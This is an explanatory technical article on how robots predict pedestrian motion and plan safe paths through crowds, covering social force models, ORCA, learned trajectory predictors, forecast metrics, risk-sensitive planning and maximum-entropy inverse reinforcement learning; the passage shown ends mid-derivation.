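# Learned models of pedestrian motion for safe robot navigation in crowds

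## The task: moving a robot through people who are also moving

Social robot navigation is the branch of robotics concerned with robots that move among pedestrians, such as a delivery robot on a sidewalk or a self-driving wheelchair in an airport terminal. The robot has to reach its destination without hitting anyone and, ideally, without getting in anyone's way. This is harder than driving around furniture because pedestrians have destinations the robot does not know, and they react to the robot while it reacts to them. Many of these robots therefore use a model of how people walk. Engineers can write the model by hand, as a rule or an equation, or use machine learning to fit one to recordings of real pedestrians.

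The field started in museums. In 1997, RHINO guided visitors around the Deutsches Museum Bonn for six days (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1999, *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot*), and a year later MINERVA did the same job in Washington. Both robots treated the visitors as obstacles that do not react, as Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*.

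Some of the clearest examples are now in airports. Singapore's Changi Airport began deploying autonomous wheelchairs in August 2026, after trials with more than 13,000 passengers (AsiaOne, *Changi Airport rolls out autonomous wheelchairs after successful trials*, 2026). Airlines there handle about 2,300 requests for wheelchair help a day, four in five of them from transfer passengers (CNA, *Changi Airport rolls out autonomous wheelchairs for transit passengers*, 2026). Dubai's airport has tried a self-driving wheelchair (Webster, *Dubai airport tries self-driving wheelchair for quicker trip from check-in to plane*, 2026), and Zurich's is trying four (Falconer, *Zurich Airport to trial self-driving wheelchairs to support passengers with reduced mobility*, 2026). *Social robot navigation* (Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues, 2025) also lists shopping assistants, museum guides and machines that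 help visually impaired people find their way. Delivery robots work on public sidewalks, which are less orderly, and McClure (2026) complains in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* that they too often fail to follow the rules there.

Robots in published experiments mostly move more slowly than the people around them. Pedestrians want to walk at about 1.34 m/s on average, according to the figure Helbing and Molnár (1995) used in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*. RHINO reached 0.8 m/s in the museum. *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) sets a limit of 1 m/s. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) capped two robots, weighing 24.5 kg and 226.8 kg, at 0.3 m/s for safety. In a hallway experiment in *Intent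 Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), the robot moved at 0.33 m/s, and researchers had to shorten its route so that it would finish each pass at about the same time as the participants.

Speed matters more than weight here because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. At 0.3 m/s, even the 226.8 kg robot has only about 10 joules, against roughly 60 for a 70 kg adult at normal walking pace, so most of the energy in a collision would come from the person. At 1 m/s, the same robot would have 113 joules. Trials at very low speed are therefore weak evidence of what a heavy robot does at walking speed.

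### The cycle

Navigation software usually works on two levels. A global planner picks a route across the map, treating the building as fixed. A local planner then steers from one waypoint to the next and responds to people in the way. Pedestrian models are part of the local planner, which runs in a loop several times a second.

The robot first senses its surroundings, typically with laser scanners and cameras, and picks out the people. RHINO did this by comparing its range readings with a map. An object detected where the map showed empty floor might be a visitor. The robot then tracks each person by linking current detections to previous ones, which gives a short history of positions and a velocity. Motion prediction uses these histories to estimate where everyone will be over the next few seconds, a span called the prediction horizon. The planner, the software that chooses path and speed,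 then picks a movement that fits the forecast. The robot carries out a fraction of a second of that movement, then repeats the process.

The loop has to run fast. Stratton's group ran it 50 times a second with simple predictions, 20 times with a neural network, and 8 times with a planner that works out the paths of people and robot together. At 8 cycles a second, someone walking at 1.34 m/s covers 17 centimeters between updates. All of these predictors used the last 3.2 seconds of movement to predict the next 4.8 seconds, in which that walker would cover more than six meters.

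Errors can enter at every stage. RHINO's sensors could not detect glass cases, and crowds standing close to the robot blocked most of the sensors. Laboratory studies often remove sensing errors on purpose. Stratton's group tracked everyone with a motion-capture system, so the robot always had accurate positions. This isolates the effect of the prediction, but a robot in an airport has to predict from less accurate information.

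### Planning as a cost to minimize

A common way to write the planning step is model predictive control (MPC): plan a few seconds ahead, carry out only the first step, then plan again. The planner gives every candidate sequence of commands a cost and looks for the cheapest. In the form that Stratton and colleagues use, slightly simplified, the problem is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_t,\dots,u_{t+T-1}}\ & \sum_{k=t}^{t+T-1} \Big[ a_g J_g(s^r_{k+1}) + a_d J_d(s^r_{k+1}, \hat{s}^{1:n}_{k+1}) + a_o J_o(s^r_{k+1}) \Big] \\
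\text{subject to}\ & s^r_{k+1} = g(s^r_k, u_k), \\
& \hat{s}^{1:n}_{k+1} = f(\text{recent positions of the robot and the } n \text{ people}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *u* is a command (a speed and a steering angle), *s^r* is the robot's position and *ŝ* stands for the predicted positions of the *n* people. *J_g* is the squared distance to the goal. *J_d* grows as the robot intrudes on people's space. *J_o* penalizes crossing the edge of the permitted area; in other versions it covers walls and furniture. The weights *a* set the relative importance of these terms. The first constraint describes how the robot responds to a command. The second, *f*, is the model of pedestrian motion. Most research on learned pedestrian models concerns which model to use for *f*, or whether a robot needs one.

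No computer can check every possible sequence of movements, so planners limit the search. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) had the robot choose among ten straight paths, 36 degrees apart, each extending one second ahead. Stratton's group sampled 2,000 candidate paths per planning cycle. *Navigating the Crowd* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) instead started from the previous cycle's answer and improved it with a numerical solver 20 times a second, planning two seconds ahead.

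Suppose a robot drives straight ahead at 0.8 m/s, and a woman 3.35 meters to the left of its path walks straight across at 1.34 m/s, toward a point two meters in front of the robot. If neither changes course or speed, both reach that point in 2.5 seconds. A planner with a 4.8-second horizon and a correct forecast can detect the collision immediately and slow the robot slightly. With a one-second horizon, it can detect the collision only when the two are about a meter and a half apart, and the robot has to brake hard or swerve.

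### Personal space

Most planners take the definition of "too close" in the cost *J_d* from the anthropologist Edward Hall. In the 1960s Hall divided the space around a person into concentric zones: intimate (out to about 45 cm), personal (to about 1.2 m), social (to about 3.6 m) and public beyond that. A stranger who comes nearer than the situation warrants causes discomfort even without contact. The final version of *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2023) describes how later researchers replaced the circles with egg shapes, because people care more about the space in front of them, and then made the shapes lopsided or let them vary with movement, age and gender.

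A planner can treat the zone as a wall it must never cross, or as a cost that rises smoothly as the robot comes nearer. A smooth cost can still let the robot through a narrow corridor where a hard boundary might leave no path. With either method, keeping more distance takes more time. In simulations by Trepella's group, adding social costs and a model of pedestrian reactions to a planner raised its average minimum distance from the nearest person from 1.10 to 1.24 meters and its travel time by about 12 percent. It is unclear whether pedestrians would notice the extra 14 centimeters. Mavrogiannis and colleagues observe that nobody has yet measured how much respecting personal space contributes to people's impression of a robot when it is one part of a full navigation system.

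### Hand-written models of pedestrians

The simplest choice for *f* is to predict that everyone stands still. A robot uses this forecast whenever it marks people on its map as fixed obstacles and plans around them. In the example above, the woman is 3.35 meters off the robot's path, so she adds no penalty to its plan. The forecast improves only because the robot measures her position again a moment later.

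The constant-velocity model assumes that a person keeps walking at the same speed and in the same direction. The predicted position is the current one plus velocity times the time step, so the robot can predict where their paths will cross. For people crossing a hall, this is often nearly right, and frequent replanning corrects small errors before they matter. The model fails when someone stops to check a phone or turns into a shop. It also ignores how people react to the robot. *Winding Through* (2021) traces two familiar failures to that omission: the freezing robot problem, in which the robot stops because every path looks unsafe, and the "reciprocal dance", in which person and robot keep sidestepping the same way.

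Helbing and Molnár built the reaction in. Their social force model treats a pedestrian as if pushes and pulls acted on the body, although the "forces" stand for motives. For pedestrian α the equation is

$$
\frac{d\vec{w}_\alpha}{dt} = \frac{1}{\tau_\alpha}\left(v^0_\alpha \vec{e}_\alpha - \vec{v}_\alpha\right) + \sum_\beta \vec{F}_{\alpha\beta} + \sum_B \vec{F}_{\alpha B} + \sum_i \vec{F}_{\alpha i} + \text{fluctuations}
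$$

The left side is the change in the velocity the pedestrian would like to have. The actual speed follows it up to a maximum. The first term on the right pulls the current velocity *v* toward the desired speed *v⁰* in the desired direction *e*. With a relaxation time τ of half a second, a pedestrian starting from rest with nobody nearby reaches about 63 percent of the desired speed in that time. The next two sums are repulsions from other pedestrians β and from walls and other borders *B*. The last sum is attraction to friends, street performers or shop windows, and the fluctuations cover everything else, such as the choice between passing on the left and on the right.

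Repulsion fades quickly with distance. With the published parameters, a stationary bystander half a meter away causes a repulsive acceleration of about 1.3 m/s², and one a meter away causes only 0.25 m/s². Around a moving pedestrian, the zone of repulsion is an ellipse stretched along the direction of travel, because that person needs the floor ahead for the next step. People outside a pedestrian's 200-degree field of view exert half as much repulsion on that pedestrian.

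Helbing and Molnár simulated crowds with this equation, leaving out attraction and fluctuations. On a walkway ten meters wide, pedestrians heading in opposite directions sorted themselves into about four lanes, and at a narrow door two opposing groups took turns, as real crowds do. The equation contains no explicit rules for forming lanes or taking turns. These results are good evidence that it captures how crowds organize themselves, but weaker evidence that it can predict where one particular person will be in three seconds, which a robot needs to know.

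### Rules that choose a velocity

Two other methods serve as standard comparisons, and both directly choose the robot's next velocity. Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), by Jur van den Berg and colleagues, models walkers as discs and considers them in pairs. For each pair, it finds every relative velocity that would bring the two into contact within a set time. If their current relative velocity is one of these, ORCA computes the smallest change that would prevent the contact, and each walker makes at least half of that change. Each neighbor therefore rules out some velocities, and the walker takes the remaining one closest to its preferred velocity. If everyone follows the rule and a permitted velocity exists, nobody collides within the set time.

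ORCA's weakness is that it relies on the pedestrian to do half of the avoiding. A pedestrian looking at a phone does not do this, and RHINO's builders had already met visitors who blocked the robot on purpose. They concluded that "one cannot necessarily expect humans to be cooperative". Researchers also use ORCA to simulate pedestrians for testing and training robots, but these simulated pedestrians can be too cooperative. Poddar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot that avoided nobody was safer than the ORCA walkers around it, because they gave way to it so readily.

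The dynamic window approach does not model people. Fox, Burgard and Thrun developed it on the robot RHINO in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (1996). The robot considers only the combinations of forward and turning speed that its motors can reach in the next moment, and discards any from which it could not stop before hitting an obstacle. It scores the rest on progress toward the goal, forward speed and distance to the next obstacle along the path. RHINO drove safely among people at up to 0.95 m/s using this method. The method ensures that the robot can stop in time if its sensors detect the obstacle and the obstacle does not move. It does not account for a person who walks into the robot's side, and the robot would not react to the woman in the example until she was close to its path.

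Trepella and colleagues compared these methods in simulation, 30 runs per scenario, first in an open hall with four to eight pedestrians and then in a map of corridors, small rooms and narrow passages. These are the shares of runs in which the robot reached its goal:

| Planner | Open hall | Corridors and rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window, with a social cost map | 100% | 42% |
| ORCA | 81% | 16% |
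| Social forces steering the robot directly | 100% | 31% |
| MPC without social forces or social costs | 100% | 81% |
| MPC with social forces predicting the people | 100% | 97% |

Almost any method works in the open hall, but the methods differ in the corridors. There, planning ahead with MPC brings the largest improvement, and predicting how people will react adds another 16 points. That last gain is probably overstated, because the simulator also moves its pedestrians by social forces, so the robot's forecasts matched them more closely than they would match real pedestrians, who don't follow such an equation.

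That mismatch is the reason to learn from data, but researchers disagree about what to learn. Some predict each pedestrian's motion and have the planner steer around it. Others use walking data to infer a reward map, which assigns a value to being on each patch of floor. A third group predicts the people and the robot together, so that each can influence the other. A fourth skips prediction and trains the robot's behavior directly. A fifth assumes any prediction will sometimes be wrong and designs the planner to allow for that. Across these groups, researchers also disagree about whether better predictions and human cooperation help real robots, whether wrong predictions cause the accidents seen in public, and what safety tests can prove.

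## Predicting each pedestrian and planning around them

The most direct way to use walking data is to train a model to forecast where each person will be, then pass the forecast to a planner, usually MPC. Researchers call this design modular because engineers can improve and test the two parts separately.

This approach is appealing partly because a camera above a square can record people walking all day with no robot present, so collecting training data doesn't expose anyone to an unfinished machine. The data need not come from similar recordings. *Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time* (2026) applied a general model of how things move in images to the standard pedestrian recordings, without training it on them, and the results were competitive with specialist predictors.

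*Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting* (Nishimura, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) gives two further reasons for this approach. First, an explicit forecast makes the robot's behavior easier to explain, because after a near miss an engineer can check whether the forecast was wrong or the plan was bad. Second, an operator can change the planner's cost function while the robot is running, for instance to make it more cautious in a hospital, whereas a robot with a single trained behavior would need retraining.

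The predictor is also easy to swap. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) ran the same planner with eight different predictors and changed nothing else. Predictors can also be small. The one that *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* used on a delivery robot has 5,800 parameters and runs in under 10 milliseconds, well within the robot's 100-millisecond planning cycle.

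### Inside a learned predictor

*Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) sorts predictors into three families. Physics-based predictors, such as the social force model, use explicit equations of motion. Planning-based predictors model where people want to go. Pattern-based predictors, including those in this section, learn regularities from recorded tracks. The survey assumes that people head for goals and do not move erratically, because without that assumption the problem would be much harder, or even ill-posed.

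*Robots That Can See* (Salzmann, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents the Human Scene Transformer, which was designed with service robots in mind. Its input covers up to two seconds of history for as many as 16 people. For each person at each moment, the input holds a position and, if the camera had a good enough view, 33 points on the body and the direction of the head. Missing observations and all future entries are set to zero, and the network fills in the future ones.

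It first turns every entry into a list of numbers, then carries information from each person's past into that person's blank future. Without the second step, the blanks for two people would be identical, and the network could not match each future to the right person.

The network then accounts for the influence of neighbors through a mechanism called attention. It compares every entry with every other, computes how relevant each one is, and mixes in information accordingly. It does this across people and times at once, because a woman's heading now may affect where the man beside her will be in one second.

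Finally, the network copies the scene *M* times and develops each copy into a different future. The forecast for person *i* at time *t* is

$$
P(x^i_t) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_{m,i,t}, \sigma_{m,i,t})
$$

where *w_m* is the probability of future *m*, and each 𝒩 is a bell-shaped distribution with a center μ and a spread σ. Everyone in the scene shares the same *w_m*, so the people within one future fit together. If two people approach head-on, each future has them passing without a collision.

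### From Social LSTM to transformers

This line of work began in 2016 with Social LSTM, by Alexandre Alahi and colleagues. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory. Social LSTM gave each pedestrian an LSTM and, at every step, pooled the memories of neighbors within a fixed window around that person. It then predicted the next position as a single bell-shaped distribution and repeated the process from there. A single bell curve poorly describes someone who might pass a pillar on either side, because a curve covering both paths would be centered on the pillar.

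Generative models dealt with this by producing many different paths. Social GAN (2018) trained two networks against each other, one to invent paths and the other to distinguish them from recorded ones. An engineer can generate any number of possible paths by feeding random numbers into the first network, but has to count how often each outcome appears to estimate its probability. Trajectron++ (2020) learns a small set of behavior types, assigns each a probability and generates paths for each type. It can also take a candidate robot path as an input.

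Transformers, which are networks built around attention, came next. Recent versions try to use attention more efficiently or give it better inputs. In *ART*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) let the network give different weights to the moments in a shared history, so that a near-collision two seconds ago can count for more than the uneventful steps since. The network then drops the neighbors who matter least. In *Legs Over Arms*, Le, Song and Xiao (2026) added body pose to a Human Scene Transformer and found that the legs were the most informative part.

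Most predictors are designed for clean tracks, but tracks from a robot's own cameras have gaps where one person hides another, swapped identities and drifting positions. In *EgoTraj-Bench*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present a model that corrects the track history while it forecasts.

### The recordings

Most of this research relies on five scenes filmed from above, known together as ETH/UCY. ETH and HOTEL come from one data set, and UNIV, ZARA1 and ZARA2 come from another called UCY. The usual test samples positions 2.5 times a second and, as in Stratton's trials, gives the model 3.2 seconds of history to predict the next 4.8. Researchers typically train on four scenes and test on the fifth. None of the scenes is very crowded. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues put the density between 0.15 and 0.31 people per square meter, so even the densest scene has about three square meters per person.

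JRDB is closer to what a robot perceives. A mobile robot with laser scanners and cameras facing all directions recorded it indoors and outdoors, originally to test how well software detects and tracks people. Salzmann and colleagues adapted it for prediction. They tested on the output of an automatic tracker instead of hand-made labels, which were so smooth that they made forecasting easier than on a real robot. They also found that prediction error is three times as high when a person first comes into view as it is with two seconds of history. People appear suddenly at doors and corners, where a robot most needs a forecast.

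JRDB is small, and its robot often stands still, so Le and colleagues steered a robot through crowded university canteens and hallways and collected three hours of data, about three times as much as JRDB contains. The best of their model's six forecasts was off by 0.39 meters on average on JRDB and by 1.1 meters on the new data. Some of that gap may come from noisier tracks, since they estimated positions from panoramic images, but it is still a reason not to expect benchmark errors to hold in a busy canteen.

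### Scoring a forecast

The standard scores are the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the horizon, and the final displacement error (FDE), the distance at the last step:

$$
\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T \rVert
$$

Suppose a man walks toward the robot's path at 1 m/s, and a model forecasts his position one, two and three seconds ahead. If it predicts that he will walk at 1.2 m/s, the errors are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 meters, so the ADE is 0.4 meters and the FDE is 0.6 meters. If it predicts that he will stop at once, the errors are 1, 2 and 3 meters, so the ADE is 2 meters. If it predicts that he will turn left at once, the ADE is about 2.8 meters.

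A model that predicts a single path tends to predict something between the possible ones. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) reports a low ADE for a model that outputs one path (0.29 meters on ETH/UCY), but the model predicted a gentle curve where people turned sharply. Best-of-*k* scoring is meant to fix this by letting the model predict *k* paths, often 20, and scoring only the one closest to the actual path. A model therefore isn't penalized for including a left turn that the man might have taken but did not. In the example, the best-of-3 ADE is 0.4.

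On ETH/UCY, best-of-20 errors fell quickly and then levelled off. The table starts with SoPhie, an early generative predictor that, like Social GAN, trains two networks against each other. The first three rows use figures from Salzmann's comparison, and the last uses figures from Li and colleagues.

| Predictor | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| SoPhie (2019) | 0.54 | 1.15 |
| Trajectron++ (2020) | 0.21 | 0.41 |
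| Human Scene Transformer (2023) | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| ART (2026) | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Eight of the nine rival methods in Li's comparison have an ADE of 0.21. The FDE has kept improving, but the differences in ADE are now around a centimeter, which is probably too little to help a planner.

A more serious problem with best-of-*k* is that it ignores the probability a model assigns to each path. Two models could make the same three forecasts for the man but assign them different probabilities. Model A assigns 80 percent to his walking on, which is what he does, and 10 percent to each alternative. Model B assigns 80 percent to his stopping and 10 percent to his walking on. Their best-of-3 scores are identical, but a planner that relies on the most likely future gets an error of 0.4 meters from A and 2 meters from B. With B, it will drive on as if he had stopped.

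Real models show the same gap. On JRDB, the closest of the Human Scene Transformer's predicted paths was off by 0.48 meters on average, and the one it rated most likely was off by 0.80. When Le's group added the positions of people's upper bodies to their model's inputs, the best-of-6 error improved slightly, from 0.39 to 0.38, but the error of the most likely path rose from 0.71 to 0.83. Adding arm angles and head direction as well brought the error of the most likely path down to 0.61. The best-of-6 error was nearly the same for all these versions. ART has 20 parallel outputs that each produce a path, but it doesn't estimate how likely each path is.

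Training with best-of-*k* also distorts the probabilities. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, proved that with many samples the model learns roughly the square root of the true distribution. If people go straight 90 percent of the time and turn 10 percent of the time, and the two outcomes are equally spread out, the model will learn 75 and 25 percent. This happens because an extra guess among many others barely lowers the error, while a guess in a rare, empty region occasionally prevents a large error. The model therefore exaggerates unlikely behavior, which makes a robot more timid than it needs to be.

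Defenders of best-of-*k* mostly concede the point and keep the score because everyone else uses it. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) acknowledges that the score favors models that predict several futures, and leaves better measures to future work. One existing alternative is the likelihood that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Another, common in driving research, adds a penalty of (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the model gave to its best path, as *Trajectory Mamba* (2025) describes. Model A's penalty would be 0.04 and model B's 0.81. In *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026), also about driving, Knoche, de Geus and Leibe object to training models for particular benchmarks. They train on the likelihood instead, so that the model learns the whole distribution, and only afterwards pick the paths that suit a given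 benchmark. This produced the best results on every metric of a leading driving benchmark, so training for good probabilities need not reduce accuracy.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested whether calibrated probabilities help a planner. They trained predictors to match stated confidence to actual frequency, so that a region predicted to contain a person 86 percent of the time would do so. They then compared each predictor with its ordinary version in simulations built from ETH/UCY. The new training improved calibration in 15 of 16 comparisons. The planner reached its goal more often with the newly trained version in 10 of the 16 and less often in 5. In one example of a worse ADE going with a safer plan, success on the ETH scene rose from 80 to 91 percent even though the ADE nearly tripled, from 1.14 to 3.25 meters. The gain was about five runs out of 44, and the robot took roughly twice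 as long, so much of the improvement may be due to caution.

### Planning with several futures

A planner that receives several possible futures must decide how to use them. Model B's forecast gave the man an 80 percent chance of stopping, a 10 percent chance of turning away and a 10 percent chance of walking into the robot's path. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 100 to a collision and 5 to slowing down.

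Planning for only the most likely future is simplest and needs the least computing, but it ignores the others. If a pedestrian has a one in ten chance of stepping into the robot's path, the robot keeps its speed and hits him one time in ten. Averaging the futures into one path is no better. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) points out that the average can fall between the real alternatives, on a path nobody is likely to take.

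A planner that minimizes expected cost weights the cost of each possible future by its probability. Keeping speed then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the robot slows down. If the chance that he walks on were only 2 percent, the expected cost would be 2 and the robot would keep its speed. This rule is sensible if the probabilities are right, but with three unranked paths, the planner can only give each a probability of one third, whatever the true odds.

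Scoring every candidate plan against many futures also takes more computing. In a traffic-weaving problem, *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) compared 4,096 robot plans using nearly 100,000 simulated human responses. This took about a quarter of a second on a graphics processor, during which a pedestrian would walk about a third of a meter.

Worst-case planning ignores probabilities and prepares for the most damaging predicted future. The robot slows down for the man even if that future has only a 2 percent probability. One person is easy to accommodate this way, but with 20 futures for each of 30 people, almost every path is blocked in some future, and the robot may freeze. Other planners are overconfident. *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) describes a driving planner that searches all combinations of its own and other drivers' paths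 for the one with the best score, weighted by probability. In effect, it counts on the other drivers to do what suits it.

Nishimura and colleagues put a dial between expected cost and caution. Their planner minimizes

$$
R_\sigma(J) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\sigma J}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[J] + \frac{\sigma}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(J)
$$

where *J* is the cost of a plan and the approximation holds when σ is small. When σ is close to zero, this is the expected cost. As σ grows, rare disasters weigh more. With a 2 percent chance of collision and σ = 0.05, keeping speed costs about 27 instead of 2, so the robot slows down. In a simulated crossing with one pedestrian, raising σ made the robot yield more often. Changing the size or width of the collision penalty had no such consistent effect, though it did change how much distance the robot kept. The caution had a price in the densest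 recording, which had 36 to 54 people in view at once: with σ = 1 the robot could not get near its goal.

### When people react to the robot

These methods all treat the forecast as independent of what the robot does. In the basic modular design, the planner tests hundreds of robot paths against the same forecast, as though the man would walk the same way whether the robot stopped or cut in front of him. The recordings encourage this assumption. ETH/UCY contains no robots, so a model trained on it has learned only how people respond to each other.

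The usual defense is frequent replanning. If the man slows down to let the robot pass, his slower pace soon shows up in his track and then in the next forecast. In Nishimura's system, the planner runs every 0.1 seconds and receives new predictions every 0.4 seconds, during which someone at normal walking pace covers about half a meter. Supporters can also argue that the error is usually on the safe side, because people tend to make room and a forecast that leaves this out makes the robot give way more than it has to. Visitors who deliberately block a robot, as some did with RHINO, are an exception, but replanning can handle them at low speed.

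Replanning corrects the forecast only after people have reacted, so the robot cannot anticipate that edging forward would make them step aside. Nishimura's group encountered this problem when they moved from replayed recordings, in which nobody reacts to the robot, to a room with five volunteers. With ordinary forecasts, the robot was unsafe at σ = 0 and too conservative at σ = 1. When they let Trajectron++ take the robot's candidate path into account, performance improved and there were no collisions. Five runs per setting are too few to establish a collision rate, but the improvement came from dropping the assumption that people's motion doesn't depend on the robot's, while keeping the rest of the modular design.

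## Inferring from walking data what pedestrians value

A predictor trained on tracks learns where people go, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers why they go there. IRL assumes that people walk as if they were maximizing a reward that depends on factors such as distance and crowding, and it estimates from recorded walks how much each factor matters. Computing the reward at each point on a floor plan gives a reward map. Reversing its sign gives a cost map, which a planner can use directly.

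The main advantage of inferring what pedestrians value is that the result can be applied in a new building. Suppose that everyone in a recording of a museum lobby walks left around the ticket queue. A model that reproduces recorded paths would also predict a left turn in a lobby where the queue is on the left, which would take pedestrians into the queue. A model that has learned how far people will walk to avoid a queue would predict that they go right.

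Shen, Habibi and How (2018) argue in *Transferable Pedestrian Motion Prediction Models at Intersections* that a model that stores a typical walking direction for each position depends on the coordinates of one street corner, so it can't be used at a corner with a different shape. Descriptions such as "on a crosswalk" or "two meters from the curb" mean the same thing everywhere, so a cost function built from them still applies. They trained such a function on 100 to 186 tracks per intersection in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then used it to predict pedestrian motion at an intersection that was not in the training data. It was significantly more accurate than an existing predictor, even though that predictor had been trained at the test intersection. According to *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019), neural networks trained directly on tracks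 tend to learn the layout of the recorded scene, which makes them less accurate elsewhere.

The largest comparison between learning preferences and copying behavior involves taxi drivers. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from Pittsburgh cabs. One model predicted each turn from the turns drivers had usually made at that intersection, given their destination. Its routes shared about 62 percent of their distance with the real ones, compared with 73 percent for predicting the fastest route and 83 percent for a model that had learned the drivers' preferences. The preference model also used the time of day and reports of accidents and congestion, which may account for some of its lead. But it applies one set of weights to every trip, whereas the turn-copying model needs examples for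 every pair of intersection and destination.

### Two uses for a learned cost

A robot can use the learned weights to predict which routes each pedestrian would prefer, then pass the forecast to its planner. Because the weights are used only to model pedestrians, the robot can follow a different objective, such as one that makes it give way more readily than a person would.

The other use of the learned weights is to steer the robot. Its planner uses them to choose the path a person would have chosen. In the earlier planning problem, an engineer sets the weights for reaching the goal and keeping clear of people, whereas here they come from walking data. Kim and Pineau, in *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that polite behavior in a crowd is hard to write as a formula but easy to demonstrate. A robot that moves as people do should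 also be easier for them to anticipate.

Steering a robot with a cost learned from pedestrians requires the extra assumption that what suits a walking person also suits the robot. People accept a stranger passing half a meter to one side, but they may not accept a 200 kg machine doing the same. Most robots also can't sidestep. A cost that accurately describes pedestrians can therefore still be a poor guide for the robot.

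### From recorded paths to weights

Each path ζ has a vector f_ζ of feature totals, here the meters walked and the number of people the walker has to squeeze past. The path's cost is θ·f_ζ, the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight in θ. The task is to find θ from the paths people took.

The weights should make the model's feature totals match, on average, those of the people in the recording. Requiring weights that make every recorded path optimal does not work, because setting all weights to zero always meets that requirement by scoring every path the same. People are also inconsistent, so often no useful set of weights makes all their choices optimal.

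Many models can match the total distance and crowding in a set of observed walks. Suppose there is a straight path through a crowd and two mirror-image detours around it, and 10 percent of people go straight. The totals are the same whether the other 90 percent all go left or split evenly. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the totals allow. Here that is the even split, since any other would add a preference that neither distance nor crowding can explain.

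Mathematically, the problem is to maximize the entropy of the path probabilities *P*(ζ) while matching the observed average totals, written f̃:

$$
\max_P\ -\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \tilde f,\quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1
$$

Give each feature constraint a multiplier θ and the last constraint a multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each *P*(ζ) to zero yields

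$$
-\log P(\zeta) - 1 - \lambda - \theta\cdot f_\zeta = 0
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{-\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}
$$

where *Z*(θ) is the sum of the numerators over all paths and makes the probabilities add up to one. The multipliers turn out to be the cost weights. A path's probability falls exponentially with its cost, so each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7, and paths with equal costs are equally likely. The model doesn't need people to calculate anything or always choose well. It only needs costlier paths to be rarer.

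Some rival methods assign probabilities to the choices at each fork instead of to whole paths. Ziebart's group illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which share their first leg. The fork-by-fork methods give the separate route a probability of 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each, and these probabilities change on the return trip. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

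To learn θ, the computer makes the recorded paths as probable as possible. The slope of their average log-probability is

$$
\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\overline{\log P(\zeta)} = \mathbb{E}_\theta[f] - \tilde f
$$

which is the totals the model expects minus the totals observed. If the model expects people to put up with more crowding than they do, the weight on crowding rises. Learning stops when the totals match. The function has no false peaks in which the search could get stuck.

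A pedestrian can walk a straight 4-meter path and squeeze past two people, or take a 6-meter detour with nobody in the way. With initial weights of 0.5 per meter and 1 per person, the penalty is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 4 for the straight path and 0.5 × 6 = 3 for the detour. The model therefore gives the straight path a probability of e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻³), or 27 percent.

Now suppose that only 10 percent of the people observed go straight. On average, the people observed walk 5.8 meters and squeeze past 0.2 people, while the model's expected values are 5.46 meters and 0.54 people. Expected minus observed is −0.34 for distance, so the distance weight falls, and +0.34 for crowding, so the crowding weight rises. Repeating small steps like this leads to weights of about 0.2 for distance and 1.3 for crowding, at which the model predicts that 10 percent go straight.

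### Counting paths without listing them

With two paths, the expected totals take one line of arithmetic. But on a floor divided into cells, where a walker can step to any of eight neighbors, 20 steps allow about 10¹⁸ sequences. The forward/backward algorithm computes the totals without listing every sequence. This works because costs add up along a path, so the factors e^(−cost) multiply, and the algorithm can reuse the calculation for any stretch that several paths share.

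The backward pass begins at the goal, which gets the value 1. Every other cell *s* gets

$$
Z'(s) = \sum_{s'} e^{-c(s,s')}\, Z'(s')
$$

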